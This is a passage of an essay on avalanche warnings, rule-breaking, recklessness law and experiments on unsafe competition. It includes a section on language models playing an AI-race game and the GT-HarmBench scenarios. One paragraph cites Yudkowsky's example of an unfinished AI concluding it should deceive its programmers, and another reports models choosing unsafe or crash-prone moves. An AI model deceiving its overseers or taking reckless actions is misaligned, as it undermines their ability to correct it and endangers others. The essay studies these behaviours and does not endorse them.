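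Alexander uses "the gap" to mean the difference between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. A rule may be the best one available even if someone is right to break it in a particular case. The gap would disappear if rules matched the reasons for them exactly, but most rules are blunt because it is easier to follow a blunt rule and to check whether others have followed it.

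Alexander rejects the objection that people who are bad at deciding cases should be just as bad at writing rules. The rule-maker may know more, or may be deciding in better conditions. The forecaster writes at a desk with data from the whole region, while her reader decides on a ridge with fresh snow in front of him.

Alexander was replying to Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, who had described two ways of treating rules more flexibly. Under the first, which Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism, a person does whatever is best overall, but counts the damage that breaking a useful rule does to the rule. Alexander agrees that a rational person decides this way, but nobody can write that method into the rule. A forecaster who told people to stay off the bowl unless the reasons for staying off were outweighed would be leaving the whole decision to them.

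Schauer favours a second approach, presumptive positivism, under which people follow a rule unless the reasons against following it outweigh the reasons for following it by more than a set margin. This narrows the gap but does not close it, because an expert must still stay away when her reasons for going outweigh her reasons against by less than the margin.

Punishment complicates the problem. A ski resort may have good reason to confiscate the pass of anyone who ducks under a closure rope, including an expert who was right that the slope was safe. Schauer would spare people whose violations officials judge to have been justified. Alexander replies that this may encourage violations by many others who wrongly think they are justified. But he admits that people find it hard to punish someone for doing what they agree was right.

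The gap also threatens Raz's idea that some directives replace a person's own reasons. *Exclusionary Rules* (2018) notes that it casts doubt on whether there are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons to disregard other reasons. If the expert can see a good reason to go, it is hard to explain why she should pretend she can't. Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, argue that the gap might be closed. Franck, in *Comments on Larry Alexander*, suspects it is more of a problem in theory than in practice.

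Franck is largely right about the skier at the trailhead. Only someone who really has found an exception is in the gap, and the skier has merely heard that three other parties are going. Those parties' disobedience can weaken one of the reasons Alexander counts, because if everyone already ignores the bulletin, one more person ignoring it does little further damage to the habit of following it. But that habit is only part of the case for staying off the bowl.

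### Closing the question in advance

One response to the gap is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise a choice one expects to be tempted by later. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster are most associated with the idea. The classic example is Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

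A skier can do something similar by parking at the foot of a gentle slope, too far from the bowl to reach it that day. Or she can give a friend $500 to keep if she skis the bowl against advice. Parking far away removes the decision at the top, and the penalty gives her a new reason to obey. Either way, she no longer has to choose between following a good rule and doing what seems best at the moment.

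She also loses the real exceptions. This is worthwhile for the fair judge in the table, who gives up 160 to avoid losing 800. The expert would give up 160 to avoid losing only 100, so she should not precommit. Precommitment therefore suits the same people whom the bulletin binds by Raz's test. But it requires some doubt about one's own future judgement, so a man who has already decided to ski the bowl and sees nothing wrong with that won't hand over $500.

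Most people bind themselves by making a rule rather than by physical means, so they can still reconsider. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends keeping certain rules, which he calls ethical injunctions, even when breaking them seems right. He gives two reasons. First, people's minds tend to produce arguments for what they already want, so a persuasive case for robbing a bank is more likely to be a sign of corrupted reasoning than a discovery. Second, some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never thought of.

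Yudkowsky argues that even a clever person shouldn't add these two facts to the calculation and break the rule if the answer still favours doing so, because the same unreliable mind would do the new calculation. He compares this person to an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers, who would want it to shut down automatically without first reconsidering whether deception might be justified. He also warns against leaving the question of whether one has outgrown a rule until one is tempted to break it, and observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics nearly always argue for laxer ones.

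The fair judge's results show why this can be sensible. On 24 of the 100 days, she concludes that the bowl is fine after all. She is right on 16 of those days, but she loses so much on the other 8 that her total loss is 640. So when she is convinced that today is an exception, she should expect to lose about 27. The poor judge is wrong on 24 of the 40 days when he is convinced.

Putting rules beyond question is dangerous, because any leader who wants obedience would like his own orders treated that way. Yudkowsky hesitates to endorse injunctions that hold in every possible state of mind. A reasonable compromise is to reserve this treatment for rules that do little harm when they are wrong and prevent something terrible when they are right. That rules out an order to attack a neighbouring country, but avalanche advice is a good candidate, because someone who wrongly stays off a bowl only misses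 a run.

Some chances to break a rule exist only because people trust others to keep it. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* gives the example of a man who tells a priest about a murder he is planning. The priest could prevent it by going to the police, but the man would never have confessed if he had expected that. Similarly, the first pair of skiers at Grandfather Couloir went down the gully because the second pair had agreed to wait for a call, so the agreement put the first pair in danger once the second pair broke it.

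### What a warning does to blame

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless only if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A warning doesn't increase the risk, but it can make someone aware of it. A skier who has never heard of weak layers may be negligent at worst. Once he has read about the weak layer in the bulletin, he would struggle to claim he didn't know, and if he announces that he has read it and is going anyway, his statement makes it easier to prove that he consciously disregarded the risk.

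The leading case about skiing shows how the parts of this test fit together. In April 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, was skiing fast and out of control at Vail, Colorado, when he flew off a knoll and hit and killed Allen Cobb. Two lower courts refused to let a charge of reckless manslaughter go to trial, one because the chance of death did not exceed 50 per cent. The Colorado Supreme Court reversed that decision in *People v. Hall* (2000). A risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below half, as it is when someone loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. Even a very high risk can be justified, as when a surgeon operates with a 75 per cent chance of killing a patient who will otherwise certainly die.

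The court held that a jury may infer awareness from a person's training, and Hall's coach had taught him to ski under control. A jury may also infer it from a written warning. But neither proves awareness, and if Hall was in fact unaware of the risk, he was not reckless, even if he should have known about it. After 18 hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him of a lesser charge (Los Angeles Times, 2000). The Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports that the charge was criminally negligent homicide and that the judge sentenced him to 90 days in jail.

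A skier who says he read the bulletin but didn't believe it may still have been reckless. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not certainty of harm, and he was aware of a risk if he thought the forecaster had a fair chance of being right. If he was convinced the slope was safe, he wasn't reckless, but he may still have been negligent. Deliberately not reading the bulletin won't help him much either, since people seldom avoid a warning unless they suspect what is in it. For crimes that require knowledge of a fact, the Code treats awareness of a high probability that the fact exists as enough, unless the person actually believes it doesn't.

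The wording of a warning matters too. Someone may know that he is doing something dangerous without thinking about whom he might hurt. If the sign at the trailhead reads only "Danger", he can say he took it to mean danger to himself, unless the forecaster mentioned groups lower down.

Other people's recklessness is a poor defence under this test, because the standard is what a law-abiding person would do, not what most skiers do. Jurors may still hesitate to call a defendant's conduct a gross departure from that standard if half the town was on the slope.

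Prosecutors rarely bring such cases over avalanches, but they did after Evan Hannibal and Tyler DeWitt set off a slide in March 2020 that buried a service road at Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel. CBS News' *Snowboarders To Serve Community Service After Legal Battle Over 2020 Avalanche* reported that the two later pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment and had to do community service, but did not have to pay the $168,000 in restitution they had faced. KUNC's *Backcountry Boarders Facing Nearly $170K In Damages Take Plea Deal* (2021) reported that prosecutors had planned to use footage from the snowboarders' own cameras, which the two had given to the state's avalanche centre. Using footage this way could make other skiers less willing to share it with forecasters.

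The Castle Peak avalanche has led to an inquiry into possible criminal negligence. Lawyers quoted in The Independent's *Ski guides in spotlight as investigators probe deadly California avalanche* had not heard of such an inquiry before over a fatal avalanche on a guided trip. When it began, nobody had established what access the guides had to the latest forecasts as they set out that morning. A warning that never reached them could not have made them aware of the danger. Employers may also have duties that private skiers don't. In August 2026, California's workplace safety agency fined the guide company $151,300, according to ABC News' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche* (2026). More than half of that was for failing to correct the hazard of travelling in avalanche terrain when the danger was rated high. The company is appealing and says it complied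 with every requirement.

### When makers expect people to ignore warnings

The futility claim also arises in lawsuits over a failure to warn. Suppose a heater causes a fire and the maker never warned anyone to keep it away from curtains. The maker may argue that nobody reads labels, so a warning would have changed nothing. Courts in some American states respond with a "heeding presumption". They assume the injured person would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker produces evidence that he would not have.

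The presumption is mainly a rule about who has to prove what. Without it, the injured person, or his family if he has died, would have to prove how he would have reacted to a label that never existed. It isn't evidence that people generally heed warnings. A maker may be able to defeat it by showing that this particular person routinely ignored similar warnings, but a general prediction that people are careless is not enough.

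Makers also have duties about misuse they can foresee. If a company knows that people stand on the top step of its ladders, it can't always rely on a label telling them not to. It may have to explain what happens when they do, or design the ladder to make standing there harder. So expecting people to be reckless can give the maker a reason to take further precautions. This is close to the added-need claim, except that the further need may be for a better ladder.

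### If you ski it anyway

The forecaster can likewise plan for people who will ignore her. She can say, "Stay off the bowl, but if you ski it anyway, go one at a time." This adds fallback advice to her main advice, telling someone who is going to disobey how to limit the harm. Going one at a time exposes only one skier to the slope at once, so the others can dig him out if an avalanche buries him.

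Advice like this seems sensible, but it creates a puzzle in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions:

1. He ought not to ski the bowl.
2. If he skis the bowl, he ought to ski it one at a time with his partners.
3. He is going to ski the bowl.
4. Therefore, he ought to ski it one at a time.
5. He can't ski it one at a time without skiing it.
6. Therefore, he ought to ski the bowl.

James Forrester's gentle-murder paradox (1984) starts from the rule that no one ought to commit murder. Someone who is going to commit a murder anyway ought at least to do it gently. But murdering gently is still murdering, so it seems to follow that he ought to commit murder, which contradicts the rule.

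One solution is to reject the step to line 4. On this view, the fallback advice only ranks the ways of skiing the bowl. Suppose staying off is worth 0, skiing one at a time −20, and skiing together −100. The advice to go one at a time is correct because −20 is better than −100, but staying off is still the best option, even though he is going to ski the bowl.

Another solution is to accept line 4 but deny that a duty to do something always implies a duty to do each part of it. Estlund made a similar point about steak and steak sauce. The skier may have a duty to ski one at a time, given what he is going to do, without having a duty to ski. The first solution explains more, because it shows why someone who disobeys the main advice still has something to get right. The skier is wrong to ski the bowl, and he does a further wrong if he takes his partners down beside him when they could have waited.

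So fallback advice doesn't logically weaken the main prohibition, but it may weaken it in practice if people who would have stayed at home hear it as permission. Suppose that 30 skiers out of 100 would ski the bowl against the forecaster's main advice, with an expected harm of 10 each, or 300 in total. If going one at a time halves the harm to each skier, the fallback advice reduces the total unless it tempts at least 30 more people onto the slope. If it reduces the harm by only a tenth, four more people are enough to raise the total. Field studies of warnings can show how many people respond this way, but the forecaster should be more willing to give fallback advice when it greatly reduces the harm to each skier.

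The forecaster can also choose whom she tells. Alexander mentions "acoustic separation", in which the public hears one rule while officials apply another, as a way of coping with the gap. She can instead keep the bulletin simple and give the fallback advice to people who are already putting on their skis. The advice can do little to tempt them, since they have already decided to go, and unlike acoustic separation, this approach doesn't require keeping anything secret from everyone else.

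Fallback advice sometimes takes more skill to follow than the main advice. According to Sharaf's report, the skiers at Castle Peak were probably close together because the guides didn't recognise the avalanche path. To go one at a time across a dangerous stretch, people have to know where it begins and ends. People who judge terrain poorly are therefore the least likely to know when to use this advice, even though they are the most likely to need it.

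## Experiments on careless rivals, visible rule-breaking and self-forecasts

People who read a warning can usually also see how others respond to it. If carelessness spreads by example, a party that skis a slope against the forecaster's advice can do harm without setting off an avalanche, because the next party may see its tracks and follow. Glover's spirals depend on this kind of influence. Laboratory games can measure it because the experimenter knows exactly what each player saw before choosing.

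### A race with a £2 prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

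At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything he had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the fraction of his moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on his group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who played unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, and one player's unsafe moves never caused a setback for the other.

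The rules make it possible to work out when a rival's carelessness should matter. If both players stick to one kind of move for nine rounds, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
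| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, always playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does, so a player gains nothing by predicting the rival's choice. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does better by matching the rival, much as an airline may not want to screen bags if other airlines don't. The release claim, in its self-interested sense, therefore has some force at these two levels.

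But players could also mix their moves, and some mixtures do much better. At 90 per cent, a player whose rival always plays unsafe can play safe once and unsafe in the other eight rounds. He then loses by half a step but keeps 16.6 points, compared with the 6.8 he could expect from playing unsafe in every round. This works because only the winner risks a setback, and that setback doesn't hurt the loser. An avalanche set off by one party, however, can hit another party below it.

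### Higher risk, the same carelessness

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. The main analysis covers 338 people and starts from the second round, when each player had seen the rival move. Players chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent.

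The researchers added the 10 per cent group later because people were not playing as the original model predicted. This group chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely statistically significant, and the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up more than two thirds of the 10 per cent group and less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

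Players who cared only about points and calculated well would have reacted far more strongly. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the rival's last one, and tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that when this tendency is strong, the model predicts unsafe play 99.2 per cent of the time at low risk, 98 per cent at medium risk and 1.9 per cent at high risk. To fit the real players, the researchers had to make the tendency very weak. A player comparing his strategy with one that earns 20 points more would switch only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

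This result gives the futility claim a little support. The maximum risk rose by half, from 60 to 90 per cent, but players were no more careful. A forecaster who raises her danger rating may fear the same response. But the players received a number without advice on what to do with it. They were also risking a bonus of a few pounds, which is a poor guide to how people treat a risk of death.

### Replies to a rival's unsafe move

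The experiment's best-known result came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after the preregistered effects failed to appear. In their fullest model, seeing the rival play unsafe multiplied a player's odds of playing unsafe in the next round by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the rival would therefore have about a 65 per cent chance after an unsafe one.

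That figure applies to players who had just played safe and were in an average position in the race. For those who had just played unsafe, the same model multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Part of either figure could have a simpler explanation: if two players in the same race both settle into careless play for their own reasons, each one's last move will predict the other's next move even if neither is reacting to the other.

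The researchers' preregistered statistical model partly deals with this by giving each pair its own general level of carelessness. The rival's unsafe move then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 57 per cent. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these figures isolates the causal effect of one move on the next, since both players' earlier moves affect everything that follows. People probably responded to careless rivals, but the size of the response is uncertain.

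In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that includes both researchers recalculated the main model from the public data and got almost the same coefficients. That rules out some arithmetic errors but doesn't test the result on new people.

Players who chose unsafe development after their rival did were acting as if they accepted the release claim. The table shows that this choice could benefit them, but not that they were entitled to make it. The experiment can't test the moral version of the claim, because unsafe development in this game endangers only the player who chooses it. It also can't test the added-need claim, because a safe move doesn't protect a player from a rival. A player who wants to take extra care against careless rivals therefore has no useful move.

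The evidence on the selection claim is weaker than it looks. Winners chose unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this is largely because the rules let an unsafe move cover 50% more ground than a safe one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much caution slows competitors in real contests.

### Does falling behind make people careless?

The paper's title overstates its evidence. In the fullest model, when both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe move by about 26%. Players who were behind were therefore more likely to play unsafe, but the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out the player's first move.

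The estimated effect of a lead reverses for a player who has just played unsafe against a safe rival. Each step of lead then multiplies the odds of another unsafe move by about 1.2. A model without separate effects for different recent moves shows no clear effect of position.

Position is also hard to study because it depends on how people have played. Careless players make more unsafe moves and get ahead, so leaders will include many careless players even if leading doesn't make anyone careless. Players who were far behind had a reason to play unsafe even if they weren't afraid, because unsafe moves earned more in every round and carried no risk for someone who was going to lose anyway.

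In the game models, whether a careful company should hold back depended partly on whether its rival would become more careful once the rival was comfortably ahead. This experiment only slightly supports the idea that it would. Leaders who had been playing safe may have felt less pressure, but the estimates don't suggest that leaders who had just played unsafe became more careful.

### How far carelessness spreads

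Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of whether replies like these could start a spiral. Suppose that an unsafe move raises the chance of an unsafe reply from 50 to 65 per cent, and that the whole of this rise is due to the rival's move. One unsafe move then causes 0.15 extra unsafe replies on average. Each of those causes 0.15 more, and so on, which gives

0.15 + 0.15² + 0.15³ + … = 0.15/0.85

or about 0.18 extra unsafe moves in all. With the smaller estimate, from 50 to 57 per cent, the total is about 0.08. A spiral that keeps itself going needs each unsafe move to cause at least one more, so carelessness in these races spread a little and then died out.

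However, each move had only one onlooker. If ten people saw an unsafe move and each reacted as strongly as the players did, it would cause 1.5 more unsafe moves in the first round of replies, and carelessness would keep growing until there was no one left to influence. People probably react less to one person among many than to a single opponent, so this is an upper estimate. Even so, the visibility of rule-breaking is important because a weak influence on each onlooker can produce a large effect if there are enough onlookers.

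An adviser can accidentally make more people aware of rule-breaking. A forecaster who complains in her bulletin that everybody skis the bowl anyway tells readers who would never have seen the tracks. If they respond as the players did, her complaint will lead more people to ski the slope. She would do better to describe the danger without commenting on other skiers, unless readers need to know that there will be people above them.

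The races can't show how much such a complaint would matter, because players saw what their rivals had done and nobody told them what other people usually did. The researchers asked about expectations only in a survey at the end, so the analysis relates people's choices to a rival's past carelessness, not to carelessness they predicted. Someone who only predicts recklessness, like the skier at the trailhead, may react less strongly than someone who has just seen it.

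### Language models in the same race

Language models can play the same games, and developers increasingly let them act on people's behalf. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. Each model played against a copy of itself. Unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and the human rate was 56 per cent.

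GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its choices followed a different pattern. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move, and measured how much its predictions relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of that reliance for humans and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Someone who knows only how often a model is careless therefore can't tell whether a careless rival would make it more careless.

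Even a high figure may not show that a model is responding to its rival. Claude Opus 5 seemed to respond strongly, but it played unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move mostly reflected the level of risk. Similarly, if two skiers both follow the avalanche bulletin and stay at home on dangerous days, each one's behaviour predicts the other's even though neither is responding to the other.

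The models may also have misunderstood the game. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time and got expected payoffs right in 16.7 per cent of cases. They didn't give this test to the seven models in the comparison, so nobody can say how many of those models' unsafe moves were deliberate risks rather than mistakes about the risk.

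### When the other side promises to be careful

Expecting others to be careful can make a player reckless. In the game of chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve does best by driving straight. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this, among many other things, in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They gave 15 language models 1,535 invented scenarios about dangers such as military escalation, each based on one of six simple games. In 39 per cent of cases, the models failed to choose what was best for both sides together.

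In a further test of six models, the researchers added a promise or a binding agreement to the text. In the chicken scenarios, models often went straight on when they learned that the other side would swerve. Because both sides received the same kind of assurance, crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with promises and 38 per cent with binding agreements.

In chicken, expecting a rival to be reckless is a reason for caution, which fits the added-need claim. In the race, by contrast, a rival's unsafe moves went with more unsafe replies. In chicken, an adviser who reassures everyone that the other side will be careful could therefore make things worse.

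The most successful change was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side. Across the six games, it raised the share of choices that were best for both sides together by 31 percentage points, whereas contracts raised it by only 3. A recommendation from a third party is close to safety advice, so this result counts against the futility claim, at least for these models. But another language model wrote the scenarios, the models usually faced copies of themselves, and no choice had any consequences. The results also depended on presentation. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the share of jointly best choices fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

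### People who do their part if others do

In the race, careless players kept the gains from their carelessness and bore the risk themselves. Safety often works more like a shared fund, in which everyone benefits from each person's efforts. Economists study this with public goods games. In a common version, four people start with 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains 0.6 tokens overall, but the contributor loses 0.6.

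Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. A third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. This method comes closer than the race to testing the release claim, because it varies only what the others do. Many people do treat others' failure to contribute as a reason to contribute less.

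The finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Herrmann and Thöni in Russia, and records the result as mixed. The share of conditional cooperators was similar to the Swiss share, but the proportions of the other types differed. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional cooperation* (2018) combined 17 replications covering over 7,000 individual observations, and conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern.

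It is harder to say why people behave this way. Ferraro and Vossler, and later Burton-Chellew and colleagues, had people play the same game against computers, so that nobody else gained from their contributions. About half still gave more when the computers gave more. They can't have been responding to the computers' fairness, so some of them had probably misunderstood the game. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand it.

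This makes it doubtful that half of all people are willing partners in Goodin's sense, ready to do their part as soon as others do theirs. It matters less to an adviser who only wants to predict what people will do, since those who copy others out of confusion still copy them. But they may stop once they understand the game better, so an adviser who explains the risk clearly might end up with fewer followers as well as fewer people imitating the careless.

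### Doing slightly less than everyone else

Contributions in these games usually fall when people play repeatedly. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, conclude that the decline comes mainly from people's wish to contribute somewhat less than others do, rather than from growing pessimism as they learn that others are selfish. The researchers asked participants how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by others, and how much they expected others to contribute.

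Small shortfalls can add up to a large decline in giving. Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, then gives 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round. Nobody is a free rider, and each person thinks he is doing nearly his share. After ten more rounds, they are giving about 3.5 tokens each. Everyone can truthfully say that the others have been giving less and less, but they have all caused the decline by giving a little less than the others gave in the round before.

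In Fischbacher and Gächter's sample, 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders. Another 12 per cent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. Contributions will usually fall faster in a group with free riders than in the example. But removing the free riders wouldn't stop the fall, because people who give slightly less than the others would still lower contributions.

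One reliable person can make a surprisingly large difference. Suppose that one member of a group of four always gives 10 tokens, and the other three each give 90 per cent of the average that the rest of the group gave last time. If those three settle at x tokens each, then

x = 0.9 × (10 + 2x)/3

which gives x = 7.5. Without the reliable member, their contributions would fall towards zero. With one, they stay at three quarters of his. He may feel that he is wasting his effort, since the other three always give less than he does, but he is the reason they give anything.

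This group is idealised, and contributions in a real one with a few free riders would settle lower. The example still counts against the futility claim, because it shows how advice that only one person follows can affect people who never listen to it. It also shows what is wrong with the release claim in such groups, since a person who lowers his contribution because others have lowered theirs gives them a reason to lower theirs again.

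### What people know about their own conduct

The skier with two plans for the morning needed to know how likely she was to carry on past the bad signs. The experiments on races give some evidence about what would help her predict this, although players weren't asked to forecast their own conduct.

Her general attitude to risk would help very little. Before the race, players chose one of six gambles with real money at stake, from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports almost no relation between this choice and how often people later played unsafe (a correlation of −0.015). The rates of unsafe play among those who chose the riskiest gamble and those who chose the safest differed by only about five percentage points, well within the margin of error. A player who considered himself cautious because he always avoided gambles would have had no good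 reason to expect that he would play cautiously in the race.

The same researchers found that changing a language model's assigned personality from the most cautious to the boldest raised its unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. The two results aren't comparable as measures of character, because the personality description is an instruction the model reads before every move, while the gamble only records something about a person beforehand.

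A player's first move in the race was a slightly better guide to their later play. Players who began with an unsafe move had 1.2 to 1.3 times the odds of playing unsafe later, depending on the model. That would raise a 50 per cent chance only to between 55 and 57 per cent, and in the fullest model the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

A player's most recent move was an even weaker guide to their next one. In the main analysis it had no clear effect. In the preregistered model, people who had just played unsafe were less likely to do so again, relative to the general level of carelessness in their pair. That result may be partly due to the statistical method, but neither analysis suggests that someone who has just been careful can be relied on to stay careful.

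The researchers' fullest model, which used everything they knew about the players, their rivals and the state of the race, explained only a little of what people did next. It scored 0.04 on a measure where 0.2 to 0.4 indicates an excellent fit. Some of this unpredictability is due to the game being short and the stakes small, but it applied to both players in a race. A player who was certain that his rival would be reckless and that he himself would be careful had little evidence for either belief.

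The plans people made in public goods games are closer to forecasts of their own conduct. Someone who says he will do his part if others do may sincerely think he is offering to match them. But if he plans to give 9 tokens when they give 10, his plan already falls short, and he should expect the others to respond. He can check for this before the game begins by writing down what he would do if everyone else did exactly what they should.

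## Accident records and field studies of warnings

A forecaster who watches skiers drive past her warning sign sees only the people who ignored it, because anyone who took her advice stayed home. To show that the advice is futile, she would have to know how many people stayed away because of it and how much danger they avoided, and she can't learn either by watching the skiers who came. She can learn more from accident records and studies of real warnings, though both have gaps.

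### When nine people in ten ignore the advice

Suppose a share h of the people who receive some advice follow it, and each of them avoids a risk r. The advice may also provoke a share v into taking more risk than they had planned, perhaps because they dislike being told what to do, or because the warning tells them where the untouched snow is. Each of these people adds a risk a. If c is the cost of the advice per person, in the same units as the risks, the advice is worth giving when

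hr > va + c

Imagine 1,000 skiers read a bulletin. A hundred follow it, 880 ignore it, and 20 choose a more dangerous slope because of it. Suppose each change of plan raises or lowers a skier's chance of dying that day by one in 1,000. The 100 who follow the bulletin reduce the expected number of deaths by 0.1, and the 20 raise it by 0.02. The bulletin therefore prevents 0.08 deaths a day, or eight over a winter with 100 such days, before counting its cost.

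The other 880 skiers don't affect the result, because they do what they would have done anyway. If another 9,000 people read the bulletin and carried on as before, compliance would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the bulletin would still prevent 0.08 deaths. Low compliance alone therefore can't show that advice is futile.

Anyone defending the futility claim has to account for the people who do respond. If everyone's risk changes by the same amount, the bulletin does more harm than good only when it provokes more people than it persuades. But the changes may be unequal, because the skiers who listen may be cautious people who would have picked a fairly safe slope anyway, while those it provokes may head for the most dangerous one. If each of the 20 it provokes adds five times the risk that each listener avoids, the bulletin leaves the total risk unchanged.

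The cost of a warning can be large because it includes the time people spend taking precautions when nothing happens. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values that time at $2.7 billion a year. However, people who ignore a siren lose no time, so if nine in ten ignored it, most of the cost would disappear along with most of the benefit. Low compliance therefore makes a warning poor value mainly when its costs are fixed, like a forecaster's salary.

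### What 715 accidents had in common

Ian McCammon's *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004) begins with the death of his friend Steve. A few weeks earlier, Steve had told McCammon his reckless days were over now that he had a young daughter. On a stormy day with high avalanche danger, Steve and his two partners met another party heading for the same pass. The two groups talked about the danger and agreed that they had to choose their routes carefully. Ten minutes later, an avalanche hit Steve's group and killed him. Some people called the group reckless, but McCammon thinks Steve believed the slope was safe.

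McCammon wanted to know how trained and intelligent people could ignore danger that looked obvious afterwards. He reviewed 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003, and counted how many of seven easily recognised signs of danger each one had, such as an obvious avalanche path or recent heavy snow. Almost three quarters of the accidents involved at least three of these signs. In 55 per cent, forecasters had rated the danger as "considerable", the third of five levels, or higher.

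McCammon then looked for cues that might have drawn people onto dangerous slopes. On average, parties exposed themselves to more danger when they knew the slope, were committed to a goal, had a clear leader or included women. (He suspects the men were trying to impress the women.) Parties also exposed themselves to more danger when they had met other people that day, and to even more if they were then heading for untracked snow.

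The last two cues matter most to the skier at the trailhead, who has just met three other parties and wants the same bowl. After meeting others, parties without formal training exposed themselves to slightly less danger, but trained parties exposed themselves to substantially more. McCammon's explanation is that an audience makes people bolder at things they think they are good at. Untracked snow made no measurable difference to parties that had met nobody. It seems to have tempted people mainly when somebody else might get there first. Forecasters had, on average, posted higher danger ratings on the days when this happened.

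Trained parties in these accidents had exposed themselves to about as much danger as untrained ones. The most highly trained took on the most danger on slopes they knew, about as much as people with little or no training. An earlier study of 344 accidents, McCammon's *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, found that trained victims were no better at avoiding dangerous places but took fewer risks overall because they took better precautions once there.

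### The trips that ended safely

McCammon's records contain only trips that ended in an accident. In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) explain why nobody can work out from such records how dangerous a cue is or how much training helps. Among the accident parties whose training McCammon could establish, 43 per cent included someone with formal training. Whether this is good or bad news depends on how many of the parties that went out were trained:

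| Trained parties as a share of all trips | Accident rate of trained parties compared with untrained ones |
|---|---|
| 20% | About three times as high |
| 43% | The same |
| 60% | About half as high |

Nobody has the count of trips that would show which row is right.

The danger scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 trained parties read a bulletin, and then 90 keep off the bowl and ten ski it. Only those ten can have an accident there, and they face as much danger as any untrained party on the same slope. An investigator who read only the accident reports might conclude that training was useless, although it had kept nine parties out of ten off the bowl. McCammon warned that his results were preliminary and showed only correlations. Johnson and colleagues mainly blame the avalanche courses and magazines that spread his findings without those warnings.

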